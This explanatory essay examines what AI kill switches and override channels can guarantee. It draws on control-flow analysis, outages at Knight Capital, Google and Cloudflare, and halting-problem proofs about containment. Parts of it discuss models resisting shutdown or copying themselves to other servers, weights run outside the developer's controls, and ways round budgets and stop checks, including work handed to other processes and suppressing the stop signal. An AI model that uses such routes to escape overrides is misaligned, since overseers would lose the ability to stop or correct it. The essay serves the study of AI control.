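# What override channels built into AI systems can and cannot guarantee

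## What an override channel is

An override channel is a path added to a system through which an outside signal or rule can halt the system, redirect it or limit what it does. Examples include the red emergency button on a lathe and the cord that cuts a jet ski's engine when the rider falls off. Companies now let AI systems run code, send messages and spend money, and developers and legislators want the same kind of device for these systems, usually called a "kill switch". If an AI system is a program, can its developer guarantee that such a path will always override the rest of the program?

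The argument that an override channel can guarantee a stop is simple. A computer carries out a program's instructions in the order the program sets. The developer can read those instructions, so she knows every branch, or point where the program goes one way or another depending on a condition. She can add a branch that quits the program if the stop signal is on. The rest of the program, however sophisticated, has no control over whether that test runs. If the test somehow fails, the operating system can end the program, and if that fails too, someone can unplug the computer.

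In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would oblige the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to keep a working means of slowing, pausing or switching off those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that had earned an operator offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year.

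For a small program the case for yes is correct, provided that the check goes in the right place.

### A stop check in ten lines

This program waters a greenhouse:

```
 1  moisture = read_sensor()
 2  if moisture < 20:
 3      minutes = 30
 4  else:
 5      minutes = 5
 6  if forecast() == "hot":
 7      minutes = minutes * 2
 8  open_valve()
 9  wait(minutes)
10  close_valve()
```

Mapping the program helps show where a stop check belongs. In *Control Flow Analysis*, Allen (1970) defined a basic block as a run of instructions that can be entered only at the first instruction and left only at the last. A control flow graph maps these blocks and the possible jumps between them. The greenhouse program has six blocks. Block A (lines 1 and 2) reads the sensor and leads to either B (line 3) or C (line 5). Both lead to D (line 6), which looks up the forecast and leads to either E (line 7) or F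 (lines 8 to 10), where the water flows. E also leads to F.

One complete route through the graph is a path. There are four:

- A, B, D, E, F: dry soil on a hot day, 60 minutes of water
- A, B, D, F: dry soil on a mild day, 30 minutes
- A, C, D, E, F: moist soil on a hot day, 10 minutes
- A, C, D, F: moist soil on a mild day, 5 minutes

Suppose the gardener asks for a stop switch. The programmer reasons that only the long waterings can do damage, so she adds a check in block B, just before line 3, that exits the program if someone has pressed the switch. She tries it on a dry morning and it works. But the third and fourth paths skip block B, so on those paths the water runs even when the switch has been pressed.

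The check belongs in a new block, S, directly in front of F. The programmer reroutes the jumps from D and E to S, so that only S leads to F. Allen's paper gives the exact test for whether this is enough. One block "back dominates" another (later usage is just "dominates") if it lies on every path from the program's entry to that other block. S back dominates F, but B does not. The programmer can confirm this for S without listing the paths, by deleting S from the graph and checking that control can no longer get from A to F. Listing them can be impractical because their number can double with each further branch, a serious problem for the Linux kernel's verifier, which examines certain programs before they run.

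Block A also lies on every path to F. A check at the top of A would cover all four paths, but it would miss a signal sent while the program waits for the forecast on line 6, which might take several seconds to arrive. Allen showed that every block except the entry has exactly one *immediate* back dominator, the back dominator closest to it. For F that is now S, so a check there leaves the smallest gap before F.

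All of this is true of the graph the programmer drew. If a second program on the same controller can open the valve, there is a path to the water that is missing from her graph and does not pass through S.

### Halting, redirecting and constraining

The check in block S halts the program. A channel can also redirect the program by replacing its behaviour, for example with a fixed five minutes of watering a day. Or it can constrain the program by letting it continue within limits, such as never watering for more than 30 minutes, whatever the sensor reads. Developers commonly build these channels in four ways.

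The simplest override channel is a polled flag. Someone outside the program sets a value, and the program reads it at chosen moments and acts on it. Block S works like this. The flag has no effect between readings, so if the gardener presses the switch after line 9 has begun a 60-minute wait, nothing happens until the wait ends. The programmer can fix this by splitting the wait into one-second pieces and reading the flag after each, but she has to remember to do something similar for every slow step in the program.

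The operating system can interrupt a program without its cooperation, whatever line it has reached, because the operating system controls which program has the processor. Unix-like systems have a mild signal, which a program can catch and handle in its own way, and a hard signal, which no ordinary program can catch. The hard signal ends the program at once, which can itself cause damage. If it is sent during line 9, line 10 never runs, the valve stays open and the greenhouse floods.

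A filter on actions sits between the program and the thing it acts on. For example, the valve's own controller might close the valve after 30 minutes, whatever command the program sends. This is a simple monitor, which is code that watches a program's actions and can block or change them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, gives the example of a chatbot company that runs each response through a classifier for unsafe text before the user sees it.

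The fourth way is to hand control to other code, which some systems need. Switching off a car's driving software at speed does not make the car safer. Song and colleagues give this as one reason off-switches are hard to build, since a specialised system has to take over critical tasks such as driving after the shutdown. They use the term "override protocol" only for procedures that replace a harmful system or output with a safe one, which may involve a person making the key choice. The main difficulty they see is that a system becomes less useful the more often it stops to ask.

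### Four conditions for a working override

The greenhouse example showed that an override can fail in several different ways. An override should meet four conditions, and failing even one can make it worthless. *Coverage* means that the system checks the override on every path that leads to the action the override governs. The check in block B failed this condition. *Integrity* means that the governed program cannot alter, skip or disable the override. A flag in the program's own memory could fail this condition because a stray instruction might reset it. *Timely trigger* means that someone or something gives the signal before the harm is done. *Safe result* means that the state the override produces is itself acceptable. A flooded greenhouse does not meet this condition.

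The first two conditions have long been known in computer security. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. A user might be hostile, so the defence had to hold against a program written to defeat it. The central idea was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete.

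"Tamperproof" corresponds to integrity, and "always invoked" corresponds to coverage. Anderson argued that if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs are part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify. Each exemption therefore adds code that must be protected and verified. For example, a maintenance script that opens the greenhouse valve without reading the flag is part of the stop switch, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

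The requirement of smallness has no counterpart among the four conditions, because it concerns how anyone could know that coverage and integrity hold. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, gave the example of the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the day, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had broken in. Anderson saw no practical way to validate every control path of such a system in operation. Hiring people to attack it was no substitute, because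 they could show that it had a flaw but not that it had none.

Anderson also warned that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit if its designers did not build in security from the start. A developer who adds a stop path to a finished program is retrofitting. But a program that can do fewer things needs a smaller check, and Anderson made an exception for a database on existing hardware whose users could only send queries. Anderson thought such a database could have a sound checking mechanism, although a hidden flaw in the underlying software would remain a risk.

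Anderson wanted the check to be small, which seems to conflict with Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics cited by Song and colleagues. It holds that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls if safety guarantees are to be possible. How complex the check must be depends largely on what it has to decide. Block S only has to tell "pressed" from "not pressed", which takes two lines of code. A check that had to tell good watering from bad would need a good deal of information about plants. A plain stop switch can stay small because whoever presses it makes that judgement, but this moves the difficulty from coverage and integrity to the timely trigger.

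Anderson's requirements offer little help with the timely trigger or the safe result. A reference monitor doesn't need anyone to trigger it, because the program's own request starts the check, and refusing to let a program read a file seldom does damage. Kill switches for AI have neither advantage. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that firms have built AI models into their daily work, which a sudden shutdown could disrupt overnight.

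### The layers of an AI system

A present-day AI system is a stack of components, though so far we have treated "the program" as a single thing. Song and colleagues distinguish the AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters. To place an override, it helps to divide the stack further, into five layers.

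The central part of the system is its weights, the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. The weights are data, and a language model's behaviour is not written as program branches, so a developer cannot insert a stop check at a particular line in them. A developer can train the model to tend to stop when told to, but that tendency is less firm than block S was.

An ordinary program runs the model's weights. It has a loop that does the arithmetic and produces the output one small piece at a time. A flag inside the loop can halt the model after any piece, but a flag alone gives the program no way to distinguish a harmful sentence from a harmless one.

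The harness is the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its tool requests. The greenhouse comparison fits best here. A model that writes a command to delete a file deletes nothing until the harness executes the command. Execution happens at line 8, and a check directly before it covers every action that goes through the harness. But if one of the tools runs any code the model writes, that code may be able to reach the network by another route or even edit the harness. The developer's graph is then incomplete, just as a second program made it incomplete in the greenhouse. Anderson's distinction between users who can only send queries and users who can program applies here too.

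The harness and the model run on servers, where an operator can end processes, withdraw passwords and cut network connections without the cooperation of the software running on them. The chips are the lowest layer. Song and colleagues describe hardware that could block or halt a job that fails an authentication check, but they say the main obstacle is still building such mechanisms and fitting them into real machines. Channels in these lower layers are harder for a model to tamper with, but they are also cruder, since cutting the power to a server ends every task on it, including legitimate ones.

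A stop order for a large system would probably have to use several layers at once. A California state report describes a stop this way, according to the article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, as a set of measures worked out with cloud providers: halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. The report recommends that independent bodies regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. It also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point raises the same objection in the ITPro article, saying that AI is on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it" first.

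Rearranging blocks cannot fix this failure of coverage. Weights are a file, and someone else can run a copy with their own harness on their own machines. The copy does not include the developer's flags, filters or server controls. It includes only what training put into the weights, which are the one layer with no place for a check.

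## Switches in ordinary software: Knight Capital, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

The experiences of Knight Capital, Google and Cloudflare show how stop checks fare in programs much larger than the greenhouse program, which had ten lines and one programmer. Unlike the developer of an AI system, these companies could read all of their code, and the code had no aim of its own. Knight Capital had no procedure for stopping its program when it went wrong. Google had a switch, but it took 40 minutes to use. Cloudflare's switch took effect within about a minute, but using it caused an outage.

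### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to the exchanges as one or more "child" orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong with SMARS. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

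SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which a flag on an order could activate. Power Peg had its own stop check: it counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. The SEC's order contains no code, but in rough outline Power Peg went from this:

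```
repeat:
    send_child_order()
    filled = filled + shares_just_traded()
    if filled >= parent_size: stop
```

to this:

```
filled = filled + shares_just_traded()
if filled >= parent_size: stop
repeat:
    send_child_order()
```

In the second version, the check is outside the loop, so the loop never ends. This did no damage for seven years because Knight no longer used the feature. The loop was a dormant branch, which is code the program can still reach but nothing currently triggers.

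In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for it to replace Power Peg, and reused the old flag to activate it. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

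The programme opened on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The market opened at 9:30. The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to millions of child orders and 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

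Knight had limits that might have contained the damage, but they were in the wrong places. Most of its checks for bad orders came before SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A price cap did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped Knight from sending orders once the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop an order. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because it had one for certain strategies of a single trading group.

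SMARS had no such stop, and Knight had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The technicians therefore looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They tried to fix it by uninstalling the new code from the seven healthy servers. Going back to the previous version is a common way to undo a bad release, but on these servers only the new code kept the flag from activating Power Peg. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, and the fault spread to all seven.

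The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation or routine monitoring of the e-mails could have prevented the failure. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the misplaced counter. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

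### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google, unlike Knight, had prepared a switch for the code that failed. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout the outage disrupted, reproduced Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within the customer's quota. Such a check has to cover every request, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, so if it crashes, requests stop getting through.

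On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, so that a fault would show up in one place before it reached the rest. But the new code ran only if the database contained a certain kind of policy, and none arrived during the release, so every region looked healthy. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, calls this kind of code a "land mine". The engineers had built a "red button" that could turn the new code off.

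Two weeks later, someone inserted a policy change that contained blank fields by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In each region Service Control reached the new branch, tried to use data that was not there and crashed. When it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. Counting from the start of the incident, the response went as follows:

- within 2 minutes, engineers were investigating
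- within 10 minutes, they had found the cause and were preparing the red button
- at about 25 minutes, the button was ready to roll out
- within 40 minutes, the rollout was complete and regions were recovering, the smaller ones first

Diagnosis took at most 10 of those 40 minutes. Preparing the button took about 15 minutes and rolling it out everywhere took about 15 more, whereas the bad policy had spread in seconds.

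The red button turned off the faulty branch, but the outage continued in the largest regions. All the copies of Service Control restarted at about the same time and overloaded the database they read from. Service Control lacked the usual protection, which makes each copy wait for a random and growing time before it tries again. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand, and the region us-central-1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. *Incident Review* (2025), by GitLab, a software company that depends on Google Cloud, reports that the outage affected GitLab's own services for 2 hours 56 minutes. Hochstein points out that a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal operation, and that this recovery mode is very hard to test.

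Google concluded that the new branch lacked proper error handling and a feature flag. A feature flag keeps new code off until someone enables it, usually for a few users at a time, whereas Google's red button turned off code that was already on everywhere. Google believes it would have caught the fault in staging if it had used a flag. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the fault appeared only two weeks after the release. The doubt is reasonable, because enabling the branch slowly would have exposed the fault only if a policy with blank fields had turned up while the branch was on in a few places. If Google had enabled it everywhere before 12 June, the outage would have been the same.

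### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and its firewall blocks malicious requests. In early December 2025 the company was changing the firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular library for building websites. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, and nobody needed it at the time, so engineers followed their standard procedure and turned it off with a killswitch.

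The firewall applies a list of rules to each request, and each rule has an action such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second list of rules, and the testing tool worked through a rule of this kind. The killswitch makes the firewall skip a rule. Cloudflare (2025) published the few lines of code that failed. Simplified, and with the killswitch written in, the program did this:

```
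for each rule:
    if killed(rule): skip it
    else if rule.action == "execute":
        rule.execute = run_second_list(rule)
    else:
        apply(rule)

# later, when collecting the results
for each rule:
    if rule.action == "execute":
        rule.execute.results = look_up_results(rule)
```

The first loop correctly skipped the killed rule. The second loop took it for granted that any rule with the action "execute" had run and had left behind an object called `rule.execute`. The killed rule had left nothing, so the last line tried to use an object that did not exist, and the visitor got an error page. A rule could take four paths through this code:

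- live, with an ordinary action
- live, with the action "execute"
- killed, with an ordinary action
- killed, with the action "execute"

Cloudflare had used the killswitch successfully "on a number of occasions", all of which took the third path, but had never used it on an "execute" rule. The error had been in the code for many years, and a check that `rule.execute` existed would have prevented the crash.

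Cloudflare sent out the killswitch setting at 08:47 UTC, and it reached the whole network within a minute. The outage affected only websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Automated alerts had gone off by 08:50, but engineers did not reverse the change until 09:11. Service returned a minute later, after an outage of about 25 minutes.

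The change broke the service within a minute, but Cloudflare took more than twenty minutes to start undoing it. *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan Cloudflare published two weeks later, partly explains the delay. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and during this outage and an earlier one on 18 November, those products kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Some internal systems were also unavailable because they depended on something that was down.

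### The three switches against the four conditions

| Condition | Knight: share counter and manual stop | Google: red button | Cloudflare: killswitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Failed: the counter was outside the loop, and no limit stood between SMARS and the market | Met: it turned off the faulty branch in every region | Met: the firewall skipped the killed rule |
| Integrity | Not challenged | Not challenged | Not challenged |
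| Timely trigger | Failed: the orders went on for about 45 minutes | Failed: up to 40 minutes, against a fault that spread in seconds | Met: the switch took effect within about a minute |
| Safe result | Failed: uninstalling the new code spread the fault | Partly met: restarts overloaded the database in the largest regions | Failed: errors on about 28% of traffic |

None of these programs worked against its own override, so these incidents did not test integrity. All three overrides still failed, which shows that an override can fail badly even when the program does not resist it.

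The Cloudflare case is the most troubling for the argument that a developer who knows every branch can always add one that stops the program. Cloudflare's engineers had added such a branch in the right place, and it ran when they asked and did what they had designed it to do. The problem came from later code, written by someone who had assumed that the branch would not be taken.

### Testing an override together with the code around it

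Like any branch, an override can double the number of paths through a program, because the code after it may run with or without the part it switches off. The Linux kernel's verifier can check every path through certain small programs before they run, but engineers working on software as large as Cloudflare's have to choose which combinations to test. The Cloudflare fault required only two conditions, a killed rule and the action "execute", so a test that killed one rule of each type would have found it.

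Ordinary use does not provide such tests, because a program runs its main path millions of times a day and its override path perhaps once a year. Meanwhile, developers change the surrounding code, and the override can stop working without anyone noticing. Knight's counter failed in this way. Cloudflare had a similar failure in 2019, when a badly written firewall rule used up processing capacity across its network. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while tidying the code (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*).

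Staged rollout is the usual remedy for untested code. A company installs a change on a small part of its system, watches for errors and extends it only if none appear. This finds a fault only if something triggers it during the rollout. Google's staged rollout missed the fault because no policy reached the faulty branch, and Knight's missed it because the New York programme had not yet opened. Cloudflare staged new software but sent configuration changes, including its killswitch setting, everywhere at once. The errors began immediately, so a trial on a few servers would have revealed them.

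After their outages, Google and Cloudflare set out to extend staged releases to the data and settings that control their programs. Google promised to roll out policy data gradually. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which releases settings in steps, monitors the effects and automatically reverses bad changes. It can handle control flags like the one behind the December outage.

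An emergency killswitch released in stages stops harm slowly, and Google's red button shows how much a delay can matter. Cloudflare says it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly, which is probably true of routine uses like the one in December. But in a real emergency, a slow release could do more damage than an untested switch. One way to avoid this is to test the switch in stages beforehand, when nothing is wrong, and keep the fast version for emergencies.

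The two companies also reconsidered what should happen when a check breaks. A check that "fails open" lets requests through, while one that "fails closed" blocks them. Google said it would make parts of Service Control fail open. Where it can, Cloudflare now falls back on the last settings that worked, and otherwise it chooses between failing open and failing closed case by case. Failing open often makes sense for a company mainly worried about outages, but it would be a poor choice for an override meant to prevent dangerous actions, because anything that crashed the check would let those actions through.

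Some faults show up only when people practise. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 2016 YouTube outage in which Google engineers tried to relieve the system by shedding load and instead set off a chain of further failures. They advise testing recovery methods fully before an emergency and checking that staff know how to use them. Another Google outage lasted longer because the company's procedures for reversing a change, which it had never tried in a test environment, were flawed, according to Google's *Emergency Response*. Google has deliberately caused failures as drills since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026, after building backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services.

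Cloudflare also turned its lessons into coding rules, which AI reviewers check in all new code. One requires a service to confirm that its dependencies are in the expected state before it proceeds, which the code that collected the rule results had not done. A stricter programming language also helps. Cloudflare's newer software, written in Rust, did not have the December error, but the 18 November outage did affect it because a programmer had used a shortcut that crashes the program when something unexpected happens.

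Repairs can also cause outages. A change made as part of the repair programme caused another Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026. According to Cloudflare (2026), engineers had been replacing a risky manual procedure with an automated one.

### Why engineers still want switches

Engineers still favour switches despite these failures. After its outage of 18 November 2025, Cloudflare listed "enabling more global kill switches for features" among its remedies (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). A killswitch brought down part of the network 17 days later, but the company kept its killswitches. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein argues that any system will eventually do something its designers did not expect, and that operators can respond better when they have more ways to change its behaviour while it runs. Hochstein also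 accepts that every such feature adds complexity, which brings failures nobody foresaw.

Hochstein suspects that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either a feature meant to improve reliability or an attempt to fix a smaller problem. The December outage and Knight's decision to uninstall its new code both fit this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence against switches than it might appear, because as a company's safeguards get better at stopping ordinary faults, they cause a larger share of the outages that remain. Successful uses of switches also attract less attention. Walcer and colleagues recall that Google narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a bad change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread.

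Cloudflare's outage of July 2019 is one of the few cases with a detailed timeline in which a switch worked. The company had a "global terminate", which could disable a single component across the whole network. At 14:02 someone proposed using it on the firewall. Staff could not log in to the control panel because the login system was down too, and some had lost their access because they rarely used it. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They activated the global terminate at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. Customers went without the firewall until 14:52, though Cloudflare's other protections kept running. The alternative was to withdraw the bad rule, which under the company's plan meant building the entire firewall twice.

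## The proof that no program can vet every AI

Knight, Google and Cloudflare could all read the code that failed them, but none foresaw what it would do. Nobody can write a program that reads any other program and correctly reports, before it runs, whether it will do harm. An override connected to such a checker would always trigger in time. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that the checker is impossible in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They concluded that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people, is impossible in principle. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), claimed only that "total containment" is impossible.

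The proof is sound, but it is about predicting programs. A developer can often stop a program without predicting anything about it.

### The halting problem

The proof rests on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input. Turing showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it in every case.

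The simplest way to find out whether a program halts is to run it and watch. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that this can confirm that a program halts, but not that it runs forever. If the program halts at step 5,000, the observer will see it halt. But if it is still running at that step, it might halt at the next one or never, so the observer can't safely conclude at any point that it won't halt.

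Reading the code more cleverly does not help either. Suppose someone has written a program `halts(p, x)` that always reports correctly whether program `p` halts on input `x`. A program is just text, so it can be the input to another program, or even to itself. A second programmer uses `halts` to write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

She then runs `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` reports that `contrary` will halt, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` reports that `contrary` will loop forever, `contrary` halts. Either way the report is wrong, so no program can correctly report whether every program will halt.

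### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as its input and acts on the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker. To show that no perfect harm checker exists, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has one, and then write a program like this:

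```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm_humans()
```

`halt_harm` first runs program `T` on input `I` in isolation, where `T` cannot hurt anyone, and then takes an action that certainly harms people. It reaches that action only if `T` halts on `I`, so `halt_harm` does harm exactly when `T` halts. A correct verdict on `halt_harm` would therefore also reveal whether `T` halts on `I`. Because this works for every `T` and every `I`, the harm checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such checker exists.

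This argument does not require the program to be intelligent. The program has two lines, and the harm could be a flooded greenhouse. A separate assumption, that a superintelligent machine could run any program, connects the argument to superintelligence.

A lot also depends on how "containable" is defined. A device that blocks every program is easy to build and never lets a harmful one through, but it fails the definition because it blocks harmless programs too. Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably regard total isolation as a waste of the machine's benefits. But a checker can take a middle course and block only the programs it cannot show to be harmless. The Linux kernel's verifier works roughly this way on a restricted class of programs.

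In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, and say that the best case is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They do not mention that a checker can be cautious enough that its only errors are rejections of harmless programs. Rejecting those programs has drawbacks, but it doesn't hurt anyone.

### Rice's theorem

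In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, not just questions about harm and halting. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. No program can answer that correctly for all agents.

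Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem covers the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, not how the program is built. Some questions about how a program is built are easy to answer. Fox gives the example of counting a machine's internal states.

This helps the developer who wants a stop check. The greenhouse programmer tested block S by deleting it and looking for another route to the valve. That test always ends because it searches a finite control flow graph. It may raise a false alarm by finding a route that no run would take. But if the graph is complete and has no route around S, every run that reaches the valve must pass through S. The programmer can therefore guarantee coverage without being able to predict what the program will do.

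Fox presents this distinction as a correction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who also appealed to Rice's theorem. The distinction weakens that appeal, but their main proof uses `halt_harm` and does not need Rice's theorem.

### Predicting, checking and stopping

The result rules out only a general method for predicting what any program will do. People often take it to also rule out checking one particular program or forcing a running program to stop, but it doesn't.

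Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable. They also show how hard it can be to tell whether even a tiny program halts. A "busy beaver" is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. When they published in 2021, the best five-state machine found so far halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-verified proof. It had no general method for the halting problem, and some of the machines needed individual proofs.

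Checking a particular program gets harder as the program becomes more general. For example, a harness may include a tool that runs any code the model writes. The harness is one fixed program, but sorting its possible inputs into harmful and harmless requires predicting what arbitrary code will do, which is the general problem again. The assumption about superintelligent machines adds this difficulty to the proof.

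An operator can stop a program without predicting what it will do. Cutting the power stops the computer whether its program was one step from finishing or would have run forever. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the halting problem that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, an unpredictable program cannot run on a computer without power.

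The same is true of automatic stops that react to events. Alfonseca and colleagues list "tripwires", which shut down an AI that becomes too dangerous, among proposed control methods. A tripwire that fires when a program opens a forbidden file responds to something the program has done. The theorem would apply only if the tripwire had to fire before every harmful act and never before a harmless one.

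### Time limits, budgets and watchdog timers

The simplest way to make sure that a program halts is to count its steps and stop it when the count reaches a limit:

```
steps = 0
while the program has not finished:
    if steps == 1,000,000: end the program
    run its next instruction
    steps = steps + 1
```

Under a limit of a million instructions, every program stops, so nobody has to know whether it would have halted by itself. But the developer cannot tell whether a program that reached the limit was stuck or about to deliver a useful result.

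This is an instruction budget. A developer can also limit how many words a model produces or how many times it uses a tool. A time limit counts seconds instead, which matters because a single instruction, such as a request to another computer, may take a long time to finish. Either kind of limit also needs integrity, so the counter must be kept where the program cannot reset it.

A watchdog timer is a countdown, usually on separate hardware, that a working program keeps resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer. A watchdog detects only missed resets, so it can't catch a program that misbehaves while continuing to reset the timer. Knight's Power Peg stayed active the whole time, so a watchdog would probably have left it running. A budget could have worked better, because a cap of 1,000 child orders per parent order would have limited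 the 212 parent orders to at most 212,000 child orders instead of millions.

Language models already run under budgets. A model normally marks the end of its answer, but nothing guarantees that it will. The software around the model therefore cuts the answer off after a fixed number of steps, as Melo and colleagues describe.

### What a limit leaves open

A program can do damage before it reaches its time limit. Knight's losses averaged roughly $10 million a minute, so even a one-minute limit would have allowed large losses. A one-second limit may be too long to stop a program from sending a harmful e-mail or deleting a database.

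Englert and colleagues showed that a program can be hard to check for harm even when it is known to stop quickly. They imagine an engineer suspected of sabotage who delivers software for controlling a railway switch. She hands over the full code and promises that its running time grows only in proportion to the length of its input. The question is whether any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working.

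No program can determine, for every control program, whether some input would make it set the switch dangerously. For any program B, we can write a control program that measures the length of its own input and runs B for that many steps. It sets the switch dangerously if B halts within those steps and safely otherwise, then stops. A longer input gives B more steps, so a dangerous input exists exactly when B would eventually halt. A program that could check every such control program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

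A limit can also miss work that the program hands to something else. If a program starts a second process, schedules a job for the next morning or rents a server from another company, ending the program does not stop that work. An operating system can apply one shared limit to a whole group of processes, but not to processes on computers it does not run.

Melo and colleagues describe a version of this problem in AI agents. The limit on the length of a model's answer applies to a single call, but an agent's harness keeps calling the model, so every call can be short while the agent as a whole runs forever. They propose a global counter that covers all the calls. They also mention a method that makes a model reason for longer by suppressing its stop signal and adding the word "Wait". A budget that relies on that signal would fail under this method.

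### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the pessimism that often goes with it. They want developers to build AI systems out of parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, rather than try to vet arbitrary systems. The first property they want is that the system always halts, which they claim makes its other properties decidable too.

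A basic neural network always halts, because it has a fixed number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is also of a fixed size, *L* bits, a checker can run the network on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and examine every output. This method fails for Englert's railway software only because its inputs can be of any length. The claim that halting is enough therefore holds only if a system's total input has a maximum size.

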